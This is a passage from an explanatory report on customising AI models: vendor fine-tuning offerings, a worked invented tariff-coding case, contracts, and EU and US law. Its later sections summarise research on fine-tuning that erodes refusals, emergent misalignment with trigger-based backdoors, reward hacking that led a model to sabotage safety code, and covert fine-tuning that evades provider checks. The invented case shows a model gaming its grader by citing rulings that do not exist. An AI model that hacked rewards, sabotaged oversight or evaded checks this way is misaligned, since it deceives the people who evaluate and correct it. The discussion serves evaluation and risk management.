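But a model may be unable to use the passages it receives. The software company C3 AI had this problem with its in-house programming system, which does not appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the pass rate on the company's coding tests was 11% with retrieval alone. Agents and tools raised the rate to about 60% for frontier models, but a response took roughly two minutes.

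With self-service fine-tuning, the customer uploads example questions with good answers, and the developer's platform trains the model automatically. This works best for a frequent task whose good answers are easier to show than to describe. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) gives the example of Indeed, a job site that sends personalised recommendations. After fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, Indeed needed 80% fewer tokens in each prompt, which helped it increase the messages it sent from under a million a month to about 20 million.

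In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader instead of example answers. This suits work where checking an answer is easier than writing one. In assisted fine-tuning, the developer's staff help prepare the data, build the tests and choose training methods that the self-service platform doesn't offer. The most extensive option changes every stage of training, starting with further pretraining on the customer's own text.

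| Option | Customer supplies | Developer does | Who normally holds the weights | When it is worth the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting and retrieval | Instructions, examples and documents | Runs its ordinary model | Developer | Always worth trying first |
| Self-service fine-tuning | Questions with good answers | Provides automated training and hosting | Developer | The task is frequent and stable, and long prompts are expensive or unreliable |
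| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Tasks and a grader | Runs the training | Developer | Answers are easy to check, and mistakes are costly |
| Assisted fine-tuning | Examples, tests and subject experts | Helps design and run the training | Developer | Self-service falls short on a valuable task |
| Training at every stage | Billions of tokens of text, tests and many experts | Assigns a research team | Developer, though the customer may have exclusive use | The business depends on knowledge that public text lacks |

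Exclusive use means that no other customer can use the model. It doesn't mean that the customer can move the model to another supplier.

### OpenAI's custom models

OpenAI launched self-service fine-tuning in August 2023 and announced its Custom Models programme that November. The programme gave selected organisations a dedicated group of researchers, who would train a version of GPT-4 for them and could modify every step of training. Customers got exclusive access to the resulting model. OpenAI said the programme particularly suited fields with "billions of tokens at minimum" of proprietary data. One billion tokens is around 750 million English words, so few companies had enough.

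In April 2024, OpenAI added assisted fine-tuning for customers with less data. It gave the example of SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that wanted a better model for customer service in Korean. The two companies worked on GPT-4 for several weeks. They reported that the quality of conversation summaries rose by 35%, accuracy at recognising what a customer wanted rose by 33%, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5.

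Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, had tried prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning, but the models still lacked knowledge of case law. To build Harvey a custom model, OpenAI added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, changed every stage of training and used feedback from attorneys. The companies reported that factual responses increased by 83%, and that attorneys preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time.

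The preference figure is striking, but the 83% increase in factual responses is hard to interpret without GPT-4's starting rate. If 30% of GPT-4's responses were factual, the custom model would reach 55%. If 50% were, it would reach about 92%. That difference would matter a great deal to a law firm. The comparison was also with GPT-4, so it doesn't establish whether the custom model would have beaten later general models.

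OpenAI's Pioneers Program of April 2025 was for a handful of startups. OpenAI's researchers would help each startup write tests for its industry, which OpenAI planned to publish. They would also help it train models for its three most important uses through reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI (2025) said that fine-tuning reasoning models took less data and effort. The tests may have been the more lasting benefit, since a company can reuse them on every later model.

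### The end of self-service at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the same page give the timetable:

- **7 May 2026:** Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start.
- **2 July 2026:** Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train new ones.
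- **23 October 2026:** Shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.
- **6 January 2027:** The remaining customers lose the ability to train new models.
- **14 January 2027:** GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with any fine-tuned models built on them.

The last two dates make training in the final months nearly useless. Customers in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that the only models they could fine-tune were GPT-4.1 models, using examples, and o4-mini, using reinforcement learning. A model trained from GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day would work for about a week. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

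OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the GPT-4.1 shutdown only three months ahead. A company that negotiates a custom model should ask for a contract that guarantees a period of use, because a published policy may not protect it.

OpenAI told customers by email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting had become cheaper and faster. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email and the views of two specialists. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both suppliers and users. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams train more than ever, while everyone else improves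 the prompts, tools and tests around a general model.

OpenAI's explanation is convincing for tasks like Indeed's, where the aim was a consistent style with a shorter prompt, but less so for a company like Harvey, whose problem was missing knowledge. The wind-down notice covers the self-service platform, so OpenAI might still negotiate separate arrangements with large customers. Voss's account fits the market better, since Amazon, Microsoft and Snowflake all expanded their training services in the second half of 2026.

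### What rivals offer in late 2026

| Developer | What a customer can have trained | Where the result runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Older models, for existing active customers until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI's API |
| Anthropic | Claude, through managed fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock (as of May 2026) | Amazon's cloud |
| Google | Gemini, through managed fine-tuning on Vertex AI (as of May 2026) | Google's cloud |
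| Amazon | Nova models, including from intermediate checkpoints, and the open-weight Ergo | Amazon's cloud for Nova, anywhere for Ergo |
| Microsoft | MAI models, under a licence to the weights | Microsoft's cloud |

Before choosing Claude or Gemini, a buyer should check which versions it can fine-tune, because a customised old model may be worse than a new general one. In its last months, OpenAI's fine-tuning platform did not offer the company's newest models.

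Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched Nova Forge in December 2025. Its main attraction is access to model checkpoints from different stages of training. A finished model is harder to adapt to a new field than an earlier checkpoint, and training it only on a company's own text can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses basic abilities. AWS therefore lets customers start from an earlier checkpoint and mix their data with data that Amazon has selected.

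The customer can choose a training stage based on how much text it has. It can train an early checkpoint on a large collection, or a later checkpoint on a medium-sized one. The later checkpoint learns more slowly but is less likely to forget. In the reinforcement learning stage, the grader can run on the customer's own systems, so a chemistry company could score answers with its private simulator. The model stays in the customer's AWS account, according to AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*.

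Nova Forge cost $100,000 a year at launch, according to a CNBC report that Lorica cites. Subscribers can also use new Nova models before they are widely available, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*. They are paying for early access and intermediate checkpoints, which outside evaluators often have to negotiate for. But the service started with Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's smaller models, and customers run the finished model on Amazon's Bedrock platform, as ITPro's *Want to build your own frontier AI model?* explains.

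The chipmaker GlobalFoundries says its customised Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at writing new code for its proprietary systems. A small model can win on a narrow task like this. But Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

Microsoft began licensing the weights of its MAI models in November 2026. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* describes this as similar to open weights but with potentially more security and control. Microsoft keeps some of that control, because customers may run the models only in its Azure cloud (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*). At first, customers can get the licence only through a consulting arrangement with Microsoft.

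Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Frontier Tuning* reports results from early customers. AT&T says its tuned model beats GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network and costs a fiftieth as much. Woven by Toyota, which writes software for automated driving, tested its fine-tuned model on cases where frontier models' code fixes had needed human rework, and the model produced a ready-to-use fix in 44% of them.

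Toyota's figure comes from a test that leaves out every case the frontier models got right. It is useful to a company that plans to use the fine-tuned model only where the frontier models fail, but it is a poor basis for replacing them, because the fine-tuned model might fail on some of the cases they got right.

Microsoft is also building a medical model that Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, will own. According to Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Mayo will use it first, and other organisations will get it through Microsoft's cloud after validation. Even a customer that owns its model therefore needs an exclusive-use clause if it wants to keep competitors from using it.

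### Apple's arrangement with Google

The largest known arrangement of this kind is between Apple and Google. In January 2026, the companies jointly announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base its next Foundation Models on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple's Foundation Models run the AI features on its devices, including Siri.

The companies did not publish the terms. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* summarises press reports that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year under a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, and would do the fine-tuning itself. One of the models was reportedly a version of Gemini with 1.2 trillion parameters, modified to run on Apple's servers.

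In June, Apple introduced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices and three on servers. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), an Apple executive said that four of them had been trained with Apple's proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can give the customer much of a larger model's ability without giving them its weights.

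The fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. The executive's description did not cover it, so it may be more closely related to Gemini than the other four are. Apple says its privacy protections are the same there as on its own servers.

Apple got a family of models that it can build into its own hardware, an arrangement that most customers can't buy. It also has the researchers to do much of the training. A smaller company that wants to distil a commercial model should first check that its contract allows it to train on the model's outputs.

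### Adapting an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, the customer holds the weights and can keep using them after the developer stops supporting the model. The customer can also train the model on its own machines, which matters to companies that don't trust a supplier's promises about stored data. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that more companies are turning to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data.

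Training a model for one organisation can take a lot of work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, first tried commercial models and LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The models improved at the target tasks but got worse at others. The company then took Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and continued its pretraining on a mixture of 200 billion tokens, followed by several rounds of further training.

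The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but Thomson Reuters' technology chief, Joel Hron, estimates that the whole two-year effort cost about $40 million, including people and infrastructure. Around 30 scientists and engineers did the core work, and the company could call on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. The model handles 5% to 10% of the AI requests in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large collections of contracts. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models handle much of the rest.

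Most companies need far less than this. AWS gives the example of Exowatt, which used 86,000 training examples to adapt a small Qwen model to analyse energy markets. On 2,000 held-out answers, the fine-tuned model beat both Claude baselines the company tried. Customers can also rent the training infrastructure. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* describes a service that manages the hardware while the customer chooses the open-weight model and training method.

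Choosing a model carries a political risk in the United States because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026, a congressional advisory commission recommended that the government restrict new uses of these models in sensitive settings, such as critical infrastructure, unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that this uncertainty has increased demand for American alternatives. Amazon released one, Ergo, in December. Companies can fine-tune, modify and redistribute it without a licence fee, according to ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026).

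Open weights are the safer choice for a company that needs to keep one model unchanged for years, because no supplier can retire them. A company that expects to replace its model every few months gains less from holding the weights. C3 AI has repeated its training process across five generations as better open models appeared.

### A project from start to finish

In this invented example, a customs broker must assign the correct ten-digit tariff code to 400,000 products a year. Each wrong code costs $8 on average in corrections and penalties. The broker already uses a general model and wants to know whether having one trained for its own work would save more than it costs.

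The broker starts with the test. It collects 12,000 past decisions on which two specialists agreed, with no product appearing twice, so that a model can't score well by remembering answers. The 2,000 most recent decisions become the held-out test set, which nobody uses until the end. Another 1,000 form a development set for checking progress, and the remaining 9,000 are for training. The broker keeps all of them on its own systems. Suppliers can also close testing services, and OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026.

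The next step is to establish a baseline. The general model gets 71% of the development set right with a simple prompt. Two weeks of work on the prompt and on retrieval from the tariff schedule raise this to 78%, the score that training has to beat.

Before any training, the broker also writes down that it will use the custom model only if that model costs less overall than the best general model on sale at the time.

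The broker chooses reinforcement fine-tuning because the answers are easy to check. Its first grader is a short program that gives a point if the correct code appears anywhere in the answer. The score on the development set soon rises from 78% to 95%. Then a specialist reads 50 answers and finds that the model now lists about four plausible codes for each product, although a customs form has room for only one. Counting only the first code in each answer, the model is right 77% of the time, so the training has not made it more accurate.

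The broker changes the grader to require exactly one code, in a fixed place. It also wants the model to explain its choice, so it has a language model award a small bonus for explanations that cite an official ruling. In the second run, the custom model starts to cite rulings that don't exist, because the grader rewards citations without checking them. For the third run, a program looks up each ruling and confirms that it concerns the chosen code. Accuracy on the development set reaches 86%, and the specialists find no new ways of exploiting the grader in the answers they read.

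On the held-out test, the custom model gets 1,720 of the 2,000 codes right and the general model gets 1,560. The difference is eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The broker also gives the custom model 200 unrelated jobs, such as drafting emails to importers, and finds no sign of forgetting.

That same week, the supplier releases a new general model, which customers can't yet fine-tune. The broker spends two days adapting its prompt on the development set and then runs the held-out test. The new model gets 1,700 codes right.

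| Invented figures, per year | Old general model | Custom model | New general model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct codes in the test | 78% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong codes | 88,000 | 56,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost of wrong codes | $704,000 | $448,000 | $480,000 |
| Cost of running the model | $20,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Upkeep of the custom model | None | $60,000 | None |
| Total | $724,000 | $516,000 | $504,000 |

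The custom model would have saved $208,000 a year compared with the old model, repaying its $280,000 development cost in about 16 months, but it costs $12,000 a year more than the new model. The $280,000 has already been spent, so it shouldn't affect which model the broker uses.

The custom model scored one point higher than the new general model, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.2 points, so the broker can't be confident that either is better. The custom model needs a lead of about 1.4 points to cover its upkeep. If its true lead were 3.2 points, the top of the range, it would save about $58,000 a year, but the broker would have to pay for training again when the supplier retired the underlying model. The broker follows its rule and stops.

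The broker keeps the test set, the cleaned decisions and the repaired grader, and can use them on the next model within days. A larger business could reasonably decide differently based on the same scores. If it had 4 million products a year and the same upkeep, the custom model's lower running cost would save it $100,000 a year after upkeep, even if the model were no more accurate than the new general one.

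## Who answers for a customised model

The customs broker's tests would show whether its custom model chose the right tariff codes and could still draft an email, but not whether the model would refuse to help a smuggler. At least two companies shape a model like this, because the developer trains the original and the customer decides what else to teach it. If the model causes harm, the contract and the law determine which of them is responsible.

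### What the contract has to settle

Large customers can negotiate their own terms, but the published ones are a useful starting point. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 contains little about custom models specifically. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and accompanying *Service Specific Terms* have a short clause on fine-tuning. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, has the most explicit terms of the three in its *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025).

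| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cohere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the training data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Owner of the trained model | Customer gets only a right to use the service | Not stated in the fine-tuning clause | Cohere |
| Exclusive use | Yes, under the Custom Models programme | Not stated | Yes |
| Developer may learn from the data | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Only if the customer opts in | Yes, and may share the data with third parties |
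| Limits on use | No training of competing models | No training of competing models | No training of competing models, and no benchmarking |
| How the arrangement can end | Model shuts down with its base model | Anthropic can end the agreement with 30 days' notice | Cohere destroys the model when the agreement ends |

Cohere's terms give it ownership of the custom model, except for the customer's data "contained in" it. That exception is hard to apply because training spreads the data's influence across the weights, and nobody can simply remove it. The customer is protected mainly by Cohere's promise to use the model only for that customer and then destroy it. A customer that leaves therefore loses the model it paid for, and should keep its own copies of the data, tests and graders.

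Providers' terms differ most on learning from customers' data. Cohere may pass fine-tuning data to third parties, whose terms may let them use it for their own purposes, which a hospital or law firm could hardly accept. OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers has better wording to copy, because it prohibits training on the customer's content except for fine-tuning solely for that customer's benefit. An Anthropic customer can permit training on its data by switching on Development Partner Mode, so the customer should control who on its staff can change that setting.

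Bans on competing models can cause trouble when a customer changes supplier. OpenAI's *Business terms* allow customers to use a model's answers to fine-tune other models within OpenAI's services. A company that built its training set from such answers should check whether it may use the set elsewhere, particularly now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. Cohere bans benchmarking, but a customer needs to compare its custom model with alternatives, so the customer should get written permission to do this and to bring in an outside tester.

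The contract also has to cover the withdrawal of the base model. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let the company keep a customer's tuning data to retrain the custom model when the base model changes. This saves the customer work, but someone has to test the new model. The French developer Mistral reserves the right to withdraw a model whose systemic risk becomes unacceptable. In its *Additional Terms* (2025), Mistral promises reasonable notice, unless a regulator requires faster action, and an effort to supply a replacement. The terms don't cover who pays to customise the replacement, so a customer should settle that in advance.

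A customer that holds the weights avoids some of these problems but has to guard the weights. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require such a customer to protect them at least as well as its own comparable secrets and to report any leak immediately. Mistral can also audit the customer once a year.

When something goes wrong, the customer usually bears most of the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both make customers responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit their needs, and generally limit their own liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $50,000 in that period and lost $2 million because of a faulty model could usually recover no more than $50,000.

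Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend customers against some copyright claims, but customisation weakens that protection. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's data or modifications. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude a model's answers from protection if the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files used to produce them.

### Why harmless training can make a model less safe

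The same weights produce a model's refusals and its other answers, so training it for a new task can accidentally weaken the refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary public datasets not designed to cause harm. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5.

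One of the datasets was Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After training on it, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama, probably because nearly every example showed the model doing as it was told. Some training settings did more damage than others, so a careful customer can reduce the harm. Adding safety examples to the training data also helped, but didn't fully restore the original behaviour.

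These are old models, and the exact rates are weak evidence of what would happen to a model from 2026. But a customer can't assume that training on harmless data leaves a model's refusals intact.

A second problem is that training a model on one bad habit can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure reflects how bad the problem can look on questions that expose it more than how often users would encounter it.

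In control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security class. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

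Later work found the same effect with training data other than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Some gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. This is a good reason to have specialists check the training examples, although it doesn't mean that a few mistakes in a hospital's records would corrupt a model, since these datasets consisted of bad advice.

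OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore a misaligned model's behaviour. It also identified a pattern of internal activity that rose when a model became misaligned, which a developer could monitor during a customer's training run.

Reinforcement fine-tuning has a similar problem, because a faulty grader can teach a model to cheat. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about how to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time.

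After ordinary safety training, that model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. The customs broker's second training run, in which the model invented rulings to score well with the grader, is a mild example of the same kind of cheating. The broker needed to repair the grader, but it should also have started the third run from the original model, so that nothing learned from the faulty graders carried over. A company in this position should test the finished model as an agent if it will work as one.

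### How developers check custom training

Developers can check the training data, the finished model and how people use it. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, checks the first two automatically. If the data contains harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer gets a list of the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Before the customer can deploy the trained model, Microsoft tests whether it gives harmful responses.

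A data check can't solve the problem that Qi and colleagues found, because the data contains nothing harmful to detect. This makes testing the finished model more important. But a test for hateful or violent answers won't show whether an agent has become more willing to delete files or hide its mistakes.

Amazon and Anthropic monitor model use differently. AWS says customers of Amazon's Nova Forge can set up their own safety guardrails with a toolkit. When they deploy a model on Amazon's SageMaker platform, classifiers check for harmful content. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, no person at Amazon reads the inputs or outputs. This protects the customer's secrets but leaves nobody at Amazon to judge ambiguous cases. Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models", even if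 the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement.

There is little public evidence on how well the checks work, and much of it comes from complaints. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file for GPT-4.1 mini that still worked with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation model had flagged none of the examples. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained a model with the same data and settings that had passed before, and this time it failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. These complaints show that false alarms probably happen, but not how often. Customers with deadlines should allow time for them.

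It is more serious when an automatic check misses a harmful model. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the checks at the time did not stop them. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues tried to evade the checks. Their fine-tuned GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and data inspection, safety tests and filters failed to detect the problem. Developers may have improved their checks since, but they don't seem to publish the miss rates a customer would need to judge them. Passing an automatic check is therefore weak evidence that a custom model is safe.

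### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", normally the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

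For training that updates every parameter, a common estimate of floating-point operations is 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose a developer trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which would put the model above the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The table compares this hypothetical model's original training with further training on as much data as Harvey and Thomson Reuters used.

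| | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 100% |
| As much data as Harvey | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.07% |
| As much data as Thomson Reuters | 200 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.3% |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 33% |

The number of parameters is the same in every row, so the test is whether the customer trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate because the model may generate many attempts at each task.

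Developers often keep their training figures secret. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original amount of training compute, the European Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10^25 operations, which would be about 2.8 trillion tokens in this example. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 operations.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. A company whose modification does reach it must document its changes, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the original provider and the company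 that modified the model may both have to comply.

Whether further training creates a new model also depends on who does it. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, and the one-third test applies only to other companies. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, which company made the modification may depend partly on who controls the weights, usually the developer. But the guidelines also treat a company as the provider if it commissions a model from someone else and markets it under its own name. If a hospital commissions a custom model and sells it, either the hospital or the developer could therefore count as the provider.

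A contract can assign the work of preparing the documents, but it can't determine who is legally the provider. In its terms, Mistral states that it is not the provider of any product a customer makes by modifying Mistral's models. A regulator could disagree after looking at who did the training and who controls the weights.

Some customers can have duties even below the threshold. If a developer has clearly excluded the European market, a company that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the provider of the model, even if it did no training. A company that uses a model only internally can also have duties if the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Separate rules apply to AI systems, and light training doesn't exempt a company that turns a model into a recruitment tool from them.

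The one-third test is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of changes in safety. If each of Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the dataset would have 3 million tokens, a five-millionth of the invented model's training data. The guidelines call the threshold indicative and allow for a small modification that significantly changes systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

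The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so it seems unlikely to pursue a customer whose small training run weakened a model's refusals. That leaves the original provider to answer for the change, and the Commission seems to expect it to anticipate smaller modifications in its risk assessment. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore has good reason to test how typical fine-tuning affects its model.

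### Modified models in US state law

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a substantially modified version of such a model. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer has to judge whether a custom version qualifies.

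The law is less clear about customers. Because the count includes the original training, a small company could arguably become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model already over the limit. The heaviest duties would still apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also focus on large frontier developers, so the main requirements of those laws won't apply to most customers.

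Under SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. This test would have been clearer and easier to apply than SB 53's, but it has the same weakness as the EU test.

Two less prominent California laws are more likely to affect an ordinary customer. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI offered to the public to publish information about their training data, and its definition of a developer includes a company that substantially changes a system by fine-tuning it. Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make every modifier liable, because the injured person still has to prove the rest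 of the case.

### Versions with fewer safeguards

Developers deliberately make some versions of their models less restrictive for security teams and governments. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some filters lifted, so capability measurements of one also apply to the other. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which approved organisations get through Trusted Access for Cyber, had further training, so it needs its own capability tests.

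The developer normally decides who gets such a version. A policy Anthropic introduced in 2024 allows it to relax its usage rules for selected government agencies if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. These models refuse less often when working with classified material. Anthropic said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement gave no results. The public also rarely learns whether CAISI has examined a particular version.

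Secrecy is reasonable for tests that involve classified material, but a developer could still name the body that tested the customised version and state whether that body finished before anyone used it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether anyone other than the seller and the buyer has checked the model.

Permission to remove one safeguard may not cover the others. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that had approval to change its content filters when it deployed a model. The check on training data still rejected violent examples that the organisation needed to build a classifier. This was inconvenient, but separate approvals make sense because a company can switch a filter back on more easily than it can undo training.

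Approved customers can lose OpenAI's copyright protection for answers, which doesn't apply when a customer has disabled a relevant safety feature. The published clause has no exception for customers whom OpenAI has allowed to disable one, so approved customers should ask for a written exception. OpenAI can also withdraw special versions at short notice. On 5 November 2026, it announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview would shut down on 1 February 2027. It recommends that customers switch to the most capable cyber model available to them.

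### How much of the original evaluation still applies

The developer's original tests of dangerous abilities remain useful if they included a helpful-only version or fine-tuning, since a customer that trains the model to sort invoices is unlikely to increase those abilities much further. The tests are less reliable if the customer adds specialist knowledge they didn't cover. A drug company that trains a model on unpublished toxicology data, for example, may give it dangerous knowledge that the original lacked.

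Tests of behaviour and refusals carry over to the custom model much less well, because even harmless training can change both. A pre-release report showing that the original model refused nearly every harmful request doesn't establish that the custom version will. Tests of external filters still apply if the custom model uses the same filters, though there may be more harmful answers to catch than before.

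Repeating the entire pre-release evaluation for every custom model would be wasteful. The developer is better placed to repeat any tests for dangerous biology or hacking, since it has the test questions and the secure systems. The customer knows which tools and records it will give the model, and can test whether the model misuses them.

The developer and the customer should both run the same safety tests on the original and the custom model, with the same prompts and filters. The tests should include harmful requests, open questions unrelated to the customer's work and, for an agent, realistic tasks with tools. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 representative harmful requests, the 3/n rule puts its true rate of harmful answers below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Both parties need to repeat the tests whenever the base model, training data or filters change, and the contract should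 name who can stop the launch if the custom model does worse than the original.
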